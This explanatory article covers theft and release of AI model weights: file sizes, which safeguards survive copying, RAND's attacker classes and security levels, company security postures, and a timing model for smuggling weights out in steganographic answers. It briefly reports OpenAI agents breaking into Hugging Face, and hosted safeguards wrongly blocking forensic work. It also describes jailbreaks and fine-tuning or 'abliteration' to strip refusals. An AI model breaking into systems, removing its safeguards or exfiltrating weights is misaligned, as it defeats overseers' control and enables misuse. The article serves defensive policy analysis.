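# Theft and release of AI model weights: how copies are obtained, fine-tuned and spread, and what can prevent it

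## What model weights are and what a copy allows

Model weights, also known as parameters, are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, they determine its answer to any input. The largest language models have a trillion or more. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with an exact copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on without the developer's consent.

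OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models as hosted models, which means they keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send questions to those servers and get answers back. Mistral, in France, and Moonshot, in China, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Weights that a developer keeps private can still leak. In a study of how to protect frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability of their time), the American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems that hold it.

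### The parts of a model, and where the money goes

Model weights can be used only with an architecture, a tokenizer and inference code. Engineers choose the architecture before training. It sets how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how each passes on its results. A typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of other learned numbers called biases. RAND follows the usual practice of counting both W and b as weights. The tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are pieces of words that the model handles as numbers; four tokens make about three English words. Inference code, which runs the finished model, loads the weights into memory and passes the tokens through the layers. The model outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The code turns these scores into probabilities, picks a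 token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Before training, the weights are random. In pre-training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real one more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. For the Qwen2 models, the total was seven trillion, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning continues the same procedure from the finished weights, with a much smaller dataset and at a tiny fraction of the cost. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or decline certain requests. Anyone with the weights and some hardware, not just the developer, can fine-tune the model further.

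Nearly all the expense of a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both several years old now, and those figures exclude the research behind the models. The same study estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would probably pay more, since the estimate seems to assume machines that many customers keep busy, but no plausible correction would bring the cost of running a model close to the cost of training it. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 GPUs. A copy runs on four to eight GPUs.

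A model's architecture and training data are poorer targets for protection than its weights. An architecture is simple enough for an engineer to remember, and many staff need to know it, so RAND considers it harder to secure than the weights. Training data often come from public sources.

### How large the files are

The size of a model's files follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

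Brown and colleagues assume that a model similar to GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. Its weights would then take up 1.8 × 10¹² × 16 = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes (TB).

Anyone with a copy can shrink the files by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value, and the model loses some quality.

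Running a model requires loading its weights into the memory of accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that do AI calculations. The minimum number of accelerators is therefore the file size of the weights divided by the memory of each accelerator, rounded up. Mistral Large 4 is a current example, with about 1.05 trillion parameters according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Its weights have been on the download platform Hugging Face since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

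| Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | Published file size | Accelerators to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 TB | no official file | about 16 |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | over 1 TB | 8 |
| 4 | 525 GB | about 610 GB | 4 |

Every example in Mistral's documentation for the model uses eight GPUs, news.at reports, and Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) specifies an eight-GPU server with over 1 TB of GPU memory. Mistral asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 chips for the 4-bit file, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. The 16-bit row simply doubles the file size and the number of eight-GPU servers, from one to two. A model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits would fill three or four of these servers, depending on the chip.

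The 4-bit file is larger than the formula predicts, at about 4.6 bits per parameter, partly because its format stores extra data. NVIDIA, which designed the format, says it divides the weights into small blocks and stores an 8-bit scaling factor for each block to reduce rounding error.

Large 4 is also a "mixture of experts" model. At each step it uses only four of its 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one that all tokens share, so about 52 billion parameters are active. This greatly reduces computation, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may use different ones.

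Volunteers have made much smaller versions of Large 4, including one of 298 GB and one, listed by Lautier, of 233 GB. Spider's Web reports that Hugging Face staff ran the model on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. The official 4-bit file would not fit in that machine, so they must have used a smaller version. Lautier adds that nobody has published a measurement of the loss in quality. The loss is steep on a far smaller model, Qwen2-7B, which Brown and colleagues compressed with a standard quantisation method. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%, fell from 70.5% in its original form to 65.6% at 3 bits per parameter, 60.3% at 2.3 bits and 34.0% at 1.5 bits. The same experiments suggest that larger models compress better, so a trillion-parameter model may well lose less.

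### What else a holder needs

A server needs memory for both the weights and the context, which is the text the model is processing. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* is a guide to running Large 4's predecessor on the serving program vLLM. It recommends the 8-bit file on eight H200 chips for contexts of up to 256,000 tokens, and the 4-bit file on four B200 chips mainly for contexts under 64,000.

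The software for running an open-weight model is easy to get, since vLLM is free and the download includes the tokenizer and a description of the architecture. A thief who took only the weight files of a hosted model would have to supply both. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. But Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind that study, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that one cannot always infer it fully, and that the thief also needs people who understand machine learning well enough to deploy the model. He called all this "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a state or a well-funded company. It is less obviously right for a lone hacker, since a gaming computer has perhaps 16 to 32 GB of ordinary memory,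 far too little to hold a 610 GB file.

### Which safeguards survive copying

Developers train some safeguards against misuse into the weights by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. The provider applies the rest on its own servers, where it screens questions and answers for forbidden content with programs called classifiers, monitors how customers use the service, and bans those who abuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, for example, reports Anthropic's disclosure that some users had put its model Claude to uses that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those users had been running a copy on someone else's machines, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and probably would not have known about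 the misuse.

| Control | Hosted model | Copy on the holder's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Users can change the weights only through tools that the provider offers, if any | Present at first; the holder can train them away |
| Classifiers | The provider can screen every exchange | Gone, unless the holder installs some |
| Monitoring | The provider can log use and look for patterns | Gone; the developer sees nothing |
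| Account bans | The provider can shut a user out | No account exists |
| Rate limits | The provider caps how much each user can ask | Only the hardware sets a limit |
| Updates | The provider replaces the model for everybody at once | The old version stays until the holder changes it |
| Withdrawal | The provider switches the model off | No effect |

Mistral sells hosted access to the same models that it publishes, so its catalogue illustrates the bottom two rows. It trained Large 4 for three more weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and by its own measurements the refusal rate on malicious hacking requests rose from about 95% to 96.6%. Users of the hosted version get such improvements without doing anything. Mistral (2025) lists Large 3, which came out in December 2025, as deprecated from 31 October 2026 and points customers to Large 4. Anyone who downloaded Large 3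 in the meantime can keep using it as long as their hardware lasts.

Only the top row of the table describes something in the files themselves, and people misread it more often than any other row. The 96.6% refusal rate comes from testing the weights as Mistral published them, so it is a poor guide to how they behave after a determined person has modified them. Nevo says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that fine-tuning removes such guardrails, so they "don't really matter" once someone has the weights. A technique called "abliteration" also alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that word on Hugging Face. Many may be variants of one another, and the count doesn't measure how capable they are, but it does show that the practice is common. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards of an open-weight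 model are "effectively meaningless". That is close to true for the few users who intend harm, but an overstatement for the many who never alter the weights they download.

Users can sometimes talk a model, including a hosted one, out of its refusals without changing its weights. This is called jailbreaking. CBS News reports that the security firm Mindgard jailbroke Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 within a week and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. The provider of a hosted model has a chance to notice the conversation, close the account and fix the weakness, but a private copy of Kimi can stay jailbroken without Moonshot ever learning of it.

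Many people have legitimate reasons to want this freedom from outside control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards of leading hosted models misclassified Hugging Face's forensic work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models to investigate, according to CBS News. The developer loses the controls in the table, and the holder of the copy decides whether to rebuild them. A business, for example, can put its own classifiers and logs around its copy.

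### Four routes to a model

Stealing the files gives an exact copy, with the same numbers and therefore the same behaviour. A developer's deliberate release also gives an exact copy, but only of the version the developer chose to publish, which may already be quantised. A thief who heavily compresses the weights to move them faster gets only an approximation.

The other two routes use only a hosted model's answers. Model extraction is the attempt to work out the model's parameters from those answers. Brown and colleagues mention two successes. One in 2016 recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a very simple kind of model, and one in 2024 recovered the exact final layer of a language model. Both targets were small, and a single layer is far from a working copy.

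In distillation, an imitator collects a hosted model's outputs and trains another model on them, without copying the original's weights. The new model has its own weights, often its own architecture, and behaves somewhat like the original, though Brown and colleagues note that such models typically perform significantly worse. The company that owns the original may still lose a good part of its commercial advantage.

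### Why nobody can recall a copy, and how long it stays valuable

Copying a file leaves the original in place, and each further copy takes only disk space. Mistral's Large 4 runs without any connection to the company's servers, as Spider's Web points out, and so would stolen weights on a thief's machines. The developer therefore cannot shut a copy down remotely. Even if investigators found one holder and wiped the disks, they could not be sure that no other copies existed. RAND's study leaves out published models because securing particular copies of a model has no value once it is public. The developer of an open-weight model retains only a licence. Large 4's licence requires anyone who sells access to the model as a service to have a separate agreement, which matters to companies that have something to lose in court.

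Stolen weights cannot be recalled, but they lose most of their commercial value once a better model is on sale, and nearly all of it once people can download an equally good one free. Mistral replaced Large 3 with Large 4 in less than eleven months, and according to Lautier, Large 4 ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general intelligence index when it came out. When Luisa Rodriguez raised this loss of value as an objection in the interview, Nevo agreed that it had some force for competition between countries, though he thought stolen weights might still give an attacker years of advantage. He did not accept it for misuse, his main worry, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has moved on to a stronger one. His argument is stronger for chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, because defenders with newer models can find and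 patch the software flaws that an old model would exploit, while a working method for making a nerve agent does not go out of date in the same way.

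## How weights are stolen from developers, and the security levels meant to stop it

To steal a hosted model, a thief has to get into the developer's systems, reach the machines that hold the weights and copy them out. Most of the methods are old, because thieves have long stolen customer records and source code the same way. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study cited above, is the usual reference. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, checked against the public record of past break-ins. It classifies attackers, lists 38 attack methods with rough odds of success, and defines five ascending security levels, SL1 to SL5.

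### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by the size of the operation they can mount. It calls the classes OC1 to OC5, for "operational capacity".

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker after easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
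| OC4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A leading state, for its top priorities | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

States can do more than these budgets suggest. RAND points out that an intelligence agency that already has hacking tools and access to communication networks pays only the extra cost of one more target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations.

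OC3 groups crime syndicates with insiders such as a disgruntled researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill but already has a badge and a login. RAND put the two together because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. Saying that a company is "at SL3" therefore covers two quite different achievements, defending against syndicates and defending against insiders.

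### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND calls each method an attack vector. To make the list, a vector needed evidence that somebody had used it successfully in the real world, or enough experts willing to vouch for it. The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising logins
- breaking the access control system
- going around that system
- attacks specific to AI
- tapping or reaching protected networks
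- physical intrusion
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which means recruiting, pressuring or planting people

RAND scored each vector from 1 to 5 on the chance that a single operation would succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points. Here are five of the vectors, with their scores converted to percentages.

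| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing staff | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Corrupting outside code that the company uses | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
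| Planting a portable device | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |

A software flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Finding one takes skilled people and time, which is why the odds jump between OC2 and OC3. Prompt updates don't help, since no update exists yet. A company can only run as little software as possible near the weights, to leave fewer flaws to find, and put further barriers behind that software. Updates still matter, because many intruders don't need a zero-day. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and the fix was more than two years old.

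Social engineering needs little more than a plausible story and an employee who believes it, and even an amateur has a roughly 50% chance of success. Operation Aurora, which took trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies, relied on targeted phishing messages. RAND calls for hardware security keys from SL2 upwards. These small devices complete a login only with the genuine site, so an attacker can't get in with only a password that an employee typed into a fake page.

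To steal weights through bribery, an attacker needs to find someone with access and offer something that person wants. Software updates can't prevent this, but developers can guard against it by giving fewer people access, requiring a second person's approval and watching for unusual behaviour.

AI companies also build their software partly from components that outsiders wrote. An attacker can slip a malicious change into one of these components and wait for the AI company's engineers to install it. The attacker needs access to the supplier, which may be much less well defended than the AI company. SL3 requires an inventory of all software, SL4 requires suppliers to follow a recognised standard when building it, and SL5 allows only software written by the company or an extremely reliable source.

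An attacker needs a few moments near the right machine to plant a device. RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a computer. Money matters less here than in other kinds of attack, and RAND gives a state using all its resources the same odds of success as a crime syndicate. SL3 includes guards who sweep the premises for such devices, and SL4 bans all devices near the weights.

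The percentages are rough estimates. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about spies, suppliers and physical entry, the methods that matter most in defending against states. "Success" means only that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights. A complete theft may require several vectors in sequence, so it could be harder than any single row of the table suggests.

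Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, since a defence that stops one will often stop the next, but a defender who considers only single attempts will still underestimate the risk.

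RAND gives OC5 a better than 80% chance of success with 20 of the 38 attack vectors, and OC1 with none. Nine vectors, including armed break-ins and getting an agent hired, are not possible for OC1 to OC3, only for states. (RAND's text counts eight, but its table lists nine.) Only a company that expects attacks from states therefore needs to plan for these nine.

### What each security level adds

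RAND defines each level by the attackers it should probably stop, and lists the measures its experts thought necessary. As a starting rule, RAND assigns a measure to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack vector it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from all lower levels.

SL1 should stop amateurs. It requires what any competent company does: regular updates, a second proof of identity at login, and logs of who opened what. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy standard security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce new flaws.

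SL2 should stop professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. A company at this level keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy, guards its data centres and pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. SL2 is not designed to stop dishonest staff, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached this level.

SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Designers have to assume that the attacker has unexpected access, whether from working at the company, having a zero-day exploit or studying the system for longer than its builders did. The level adds most of the controls on staff described below. It also calls for an elite outside team that attacks the company with full knowledge of its designs and code, and for honeypots, which are decoys that honest users have no reason to touch.

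SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so dedicated hardware has to enforce the limits there, including a cap on how fast data can leave. The developer also periodically tests its employees' integrity, vets its investors, and regularly tries to steal its own weights.

RAND states the goal of SL5 more cautiously, saying one "could plausibly" claim that such a system stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL5, weights are kept on a completely isolated network, nobody enters unsupervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most secret intelligence. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community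 to reach SL5.

The levels also differ in the number of independent barriers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If, for illustration, an attacker had a 20% chance of getting through each barrier, the chance of getting through all of them would be 4% with two barriers, 0.16% with four and about 0.0003% with eight. These figures hold only if the barriers are independent. If an administrator can switch off three of them from one account, those three protect the weights no better than one barrier would, which is why RAND worries about insiders at every level from SL2 up.

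The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL2 is therefore close to professional consensus, while SL5 is a well-informed guess that nobody has tested. RAND presents the lists as a guide for security teams, not as a standard to certify against. It also says that its analysis assumes a foreign thief working in secret. Weights are much harder to protect if the company's own government is willing to use its domestic powers to get them.

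### How the controls on staff and storage work

A company cannot guard copies it has lost track of, so central storage comes before the other controls. The company keeps the weights in one place or very few, makes every program that needs them get them from there, and records all requests in a single log. This is hard because RAND counts five settings in which a company uses weights: training, research, internal use, the public service and customers' own premises. Each can lead to another copy. RAND estimates that a syndicate has a 40 to 60% chance of exploiting some less secure copy, and that a state agency has a chance of over 80%.

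Least privilege means that each employee and each program gets only the access that the job requires. Someone who steals a recruiter's password gets only a recruiter's access and must find a way to extend it. Even so, RAND expects a syndicate to succeed at this more than 80% of the time against a company at SL1, where least privilege is already required. The principle will not stop a skilled intruder, but it slows intruders down and gives the monitoring team a chance to notice them.

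Under two-person authorisation, which RAND calls multiparty authorisation, the system holds a sensitive request until a second authorised person approves it, so one bribed engineer cannot get a request through alone. The rule fails if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, or if a single administrator can change the software that enforces it.

Most people who work with a model never need its weight files. If a researcher wants to run a test or fine-tune a version, a small program running where the weights are stored can do it and return the result. This program, called a hardened interface, has no command for copying the weights. Its programmers keep it short and use very little outside code, because every extra line may contain a flaw.

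One of the sharpest disputes among RAND's experts was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Hardened interfaces also ease this dispute. They give both sides most of what they want by letting hundreds of researchers use the model while only a few engineers can access the weight files directly.

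Insider programmes cover the people who still have access to the weights. At SL3, the company tells staff that it monitors every interaction with the weights, and gives them a way to report concerns about colleagues. SL4 adds integrity tests for staff. However, some insiders are spies from their first day. RAND estimates that an ordinary state operation has a 40 to 60% chance of getting its own candidate hired, and that a top-priority operation has a chance of over 80%.

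An isolated network has no connection to the outside, so a hacker in another country cannot send it commands. Someone has to carry data in and out by hand, past guards who can search them. Isolation stops many attacks, but RAND still gives OC5 a 60 to 80% chance of getting into an isolated network, against 20 to 40% for OC4. Customers also have to reach a hosted model, so it cannot run on an isolated network. SL5 makes an exception for weights in production use, and RAND hoped that someone would develop special hardware to protect them.

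### Where the companies stand

RAND (2024) recommended seven measures for companies to take immediately. It advised them to store weights centrally, authorise fewer people to access them, harden the interfaces used for access, run programmes against insider threats, layer their defences, have outsiders test those defences by attacking them, and use confidential computing, which protects weights in memory while the model runs. None of these measures was in wide use at the time, but RAND thought all were feasible within a year.

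OpenAI started to tighten its rules that summer. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, describes a policy of "information tenting", under which staff could discuss a secret project only with colleagues inside its "tent". During the development of the model o1, code-named Strawberry, employees had to check that a colleague was in the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. The company also moved much of its technology onto computers without an internet connection, put fingerprint readers on some doors and blocked any internet connection it had not specifically approved. The effort sped up in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model, which OpenAI accused it of building by distillation. Several of these steps resemble RAND's measures for SL3 and above. But the account comes from people inside OpenAI, and a list of measures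 is little evidence of how thoroughly a company applies them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security requirements to what a model can do, and the company brought the policy's ASL-3 level into force in 2025. ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 therefore demands less than RAND's similarly named SL3, whose definition of an insider includes a senior member of the research team.

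Critics say that Anthropic has failed to meet even this standard. Claude runs partly in data centres owned by other companies, including Amazon, and the critics give the example of a senior Amazon executive who decides to take a copy. They argue that Anthropic's promise to stop corporate espionage covers him. The policy treats a data centre operator's staff as outside suppliers, so the exception for sophisticated insiders does not apply to them, and it requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard on a partner's machines. On that reading, the critics are right about what Anthropic promised, but not necessarily that it has broken the promise. Defenders of the company have fairly asked which particular attack would get past its controls, but outsiders cannot answer without seeing the controls.

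In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers with advanced techniques, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). This admission is more credible than a claim of strong security would be, because it does not obviously benefit the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) links to a redacted version of the report.

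On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report and, in the version carried by Daily Sabah, did not say who made the assessments or what they tested. Those details matter because no official body awards these levels, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a company's insider programme counts as complete.

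One critic, former White House National Security Council official Brianna Rosen, spoke under her own name. She has studied both companies' practices and now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to newmoney's *Financial Times*. She said the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Mehta quotes her, and well below the level needed to protect against China.

The companies did not dispute the rating in the replies that ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports. Anthropic said stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the strongest models was a matter of national security on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that OpenAI did not respond immediately,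 so its reply may have come later.

The anonymous rating, Rosen's judgment and Anthropic's own admission make it unlikely that either company is at SL4. SL3 is the level that should stop insiders, so a company just below it may have trouble stopping theft by its own staff. Most press accounts therefore slightly overstate the companies' security when they conclude that the companies can cope with criminals but not with states.

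### What stronger AI hacking does to the levels

RAND classified attackers by their people and money, but AI changes how much hacking the same people and money can accomplish. OC3 means ten experienced professionals working for several months. OpenAI agents, rather than paid hackers, broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If a capable individual with a good model can do the work of ten, a company with every SL2 measure in place no longer has SL2 security, because the attackers those measures were meant to stop would have OC3 capabilities. RAND anticipated some of this, marking seven vectors, including social engineering and password cracking, as liable to change very rapidly.

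Defenders can use the same tools. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. Before the fixes, an attacker with a comparable model could have searched for the same flaws, though nobody can say how exposed the company was without knowing how many were serious. A developer can use its newest model on its own systems before anyone else has it, but this advantage helps only if the company fixes flaws faster than rival models catch up.

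Encryption may weaken as well. In the week of the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though American officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema reports concerns that foreign agencies are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Thieves could do the same with encrypted weights, but if they had to wait five years to decrypt them, the model would be old by then.

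### What security costs in speed

Strong security slows research. Mehta reports that, according to Rosen, the companies still need to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which slow everyday work. RAND's experts argued most about measures like these, which hurt productivity, collaboration and culture.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by six weeks, from November to January, to improve the protection of its weights and the alignment of its models (making them act as their developers intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it if progress was not good enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

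Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it is replacing outside software with its own, which RAND asks for at SL5.

Amodei wrote that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months. The gap with China gives a rough break-even point for a six-week delay. If a theft by a Chinese rival would wipe out the whole lead, the delay saves more time than it uses, on average, when it lowers the probability of theft by more than 6/52, or about 12 percentage points, for a one-year lead, and by more than 6/26, or about 23 points, for a six-month lead.

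That is a demanding threshold, but the calculation leaves out several benefits of the delay. Some of the six weeks goes to alignment work, and the new clusters will protect later models too. More importantly, the calculation counts only the lost lead, not the harm someone might do with the stolen model. If that harm were included, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

The company and the public do not face the same sum, however. Anthropic loses ground to American rivals who keep training, while much of the benefit of a theft that never happens goes to people who have never heard of Anthropic. One would expect companies in that position to spend too little on security even if they are run by conscientious people. This is the best argument for the view of Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA. She told the Financial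 Times, as Mehta quotes her, that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". (Neuberger was also one of the experts whom RAND consulted in 2024, so she is not an entirely separate voice.)

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter, takes a harsher view of the delay. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus of 26 October, which said the reason was to protect its weights and warned that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The newsletter reads the later announcement as publicity. It may be partly that, but the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, since false statements to investors carry legal penalties, as the newsletter concedes. Outsiders cannot judge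 whether the six weeks improved security much.

### What weight security leaves exposed

A company that fully protects its weights can still lose much of what makes them valuable, because its researchers know how it trained the model: which techniques worked, which failed and how to get more out of the same chips. In a second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge "algorithmic insights". As a measure of its worth, they report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years out of date is three halvings behind and needs eight times as much computation to match the leader, unless someone tells it how the leader does it.

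Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are small and scattered across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of people who change jobs. A researcher can reveal one in conversation without meaning to, and limits on how much data can leave the building won't prevent that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for the theft of insights. Participants in their study rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For weights, though, RAND's experts gave amateurs little chance of succeeding through bribery.

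The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing a project so that few people know all of it, as with OpenAI's tents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels to go on top of the levels for weights, because access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. They think companies can probably start on the first three levels now. The top two may require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

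A company might reasonably want level 4 security for its weights and only level 2 for its insights, since the higher insight levels interfere with conversations between researchers, which make up much of research.

Stolen weights give a thief a model he can run immediately, but not the knowledge to build the next one. If he steals insights instead, he still needs chips and data to train a model before he can run anything. Weights therefore matter far more for misuse by a terrorist group. In competition between states with large data centres, insights may be worth as much or more, so protecting weights at SL4 or SL5 would not solve the whole problem for a government concerned mainly about China.

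### The public record of thefts

Very few thefts of weights are publicly known. RAND counted one or two leaks of leading models, involving Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, the weights got out through people the developer had given access to. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report about OpenAI and Anthropic contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen a model from either company.

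No stolen copy of a frontier model has come to light, although intelligence agencies have had several years to steal one. This is some evidence that the danger from criminals is exaggerated, since they would probably try to sell a stolen model or demand a ransom for it. It is very little evidence about the danger from states. Copying a file leaves the original in place, a state that wants to use a stolen model has every reason to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovers the theft has its own reasons to keep quiet.

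RAND reports that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers last for years before anyone notices. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. These experts cannot show their evidence, and people in their profession may be inclined to overestimate espionage. But organisations with far more experience of secrecy than any AI company, including American intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches.

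The lack of news about a state stealing a frontier model should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it has happened. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that some state has already stolen one, and that nine out of ten such thefts would stay hidden. Hearing of no theft should then lower your estimate to 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18%. The 20% is invented, but a reader who starts at 2% will also end up only slightly lower.

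## Moving terabytes of weights out of a data centre

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, writes that they can leave either physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the data centre's internet connection. A disk that holds the 3.6 TB of a model like GPT-4 fits in a coat pocket, so guards and searches have to stop physical theft. Over the internet, the weights' size makes them slow to send, and the developer can make the transfer slower by limiting the connection's speed. Sending 3.6 TB takes eight hours at one gigabit a second and 33 days at ten megabits a second, whereas a file of stolen passwords would take seconds at either speed.

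A busy service weakens this protection. The machines that run a hosted model send answers to customers all day, so the developer cannot close the connection or limit it to less than the answers need. An intruder who controls those machines can try to hide pieces of the weights inside answers that look normal. Hiding data inside ordinary-looking data is called steganography.

### How long a theft would take

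Brown and colleagues built a simple model of weight theft. The attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights, but works remotely and can collect data only through customer accounts he controls. The developer has a fixed chance each day of noticing the theft, and an incomplete copy counts as a failure.

days needed = size × compression factor ÷ (egress per user per day × accounts × usable share)

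chance of success = (1 − daily detection rate)^days

In the text-only case, each user receives ten pages a day, which is 5,000 words or 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the text for hidden data. That gives 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 MB. The weights come to 28.8 trillion bits, so the theft takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the chance of success is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Shrinking the weights to 1/32 of their size first reduces the time to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%.

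The other cases add one image a day, then half an hour of speech, then half an hour of video.

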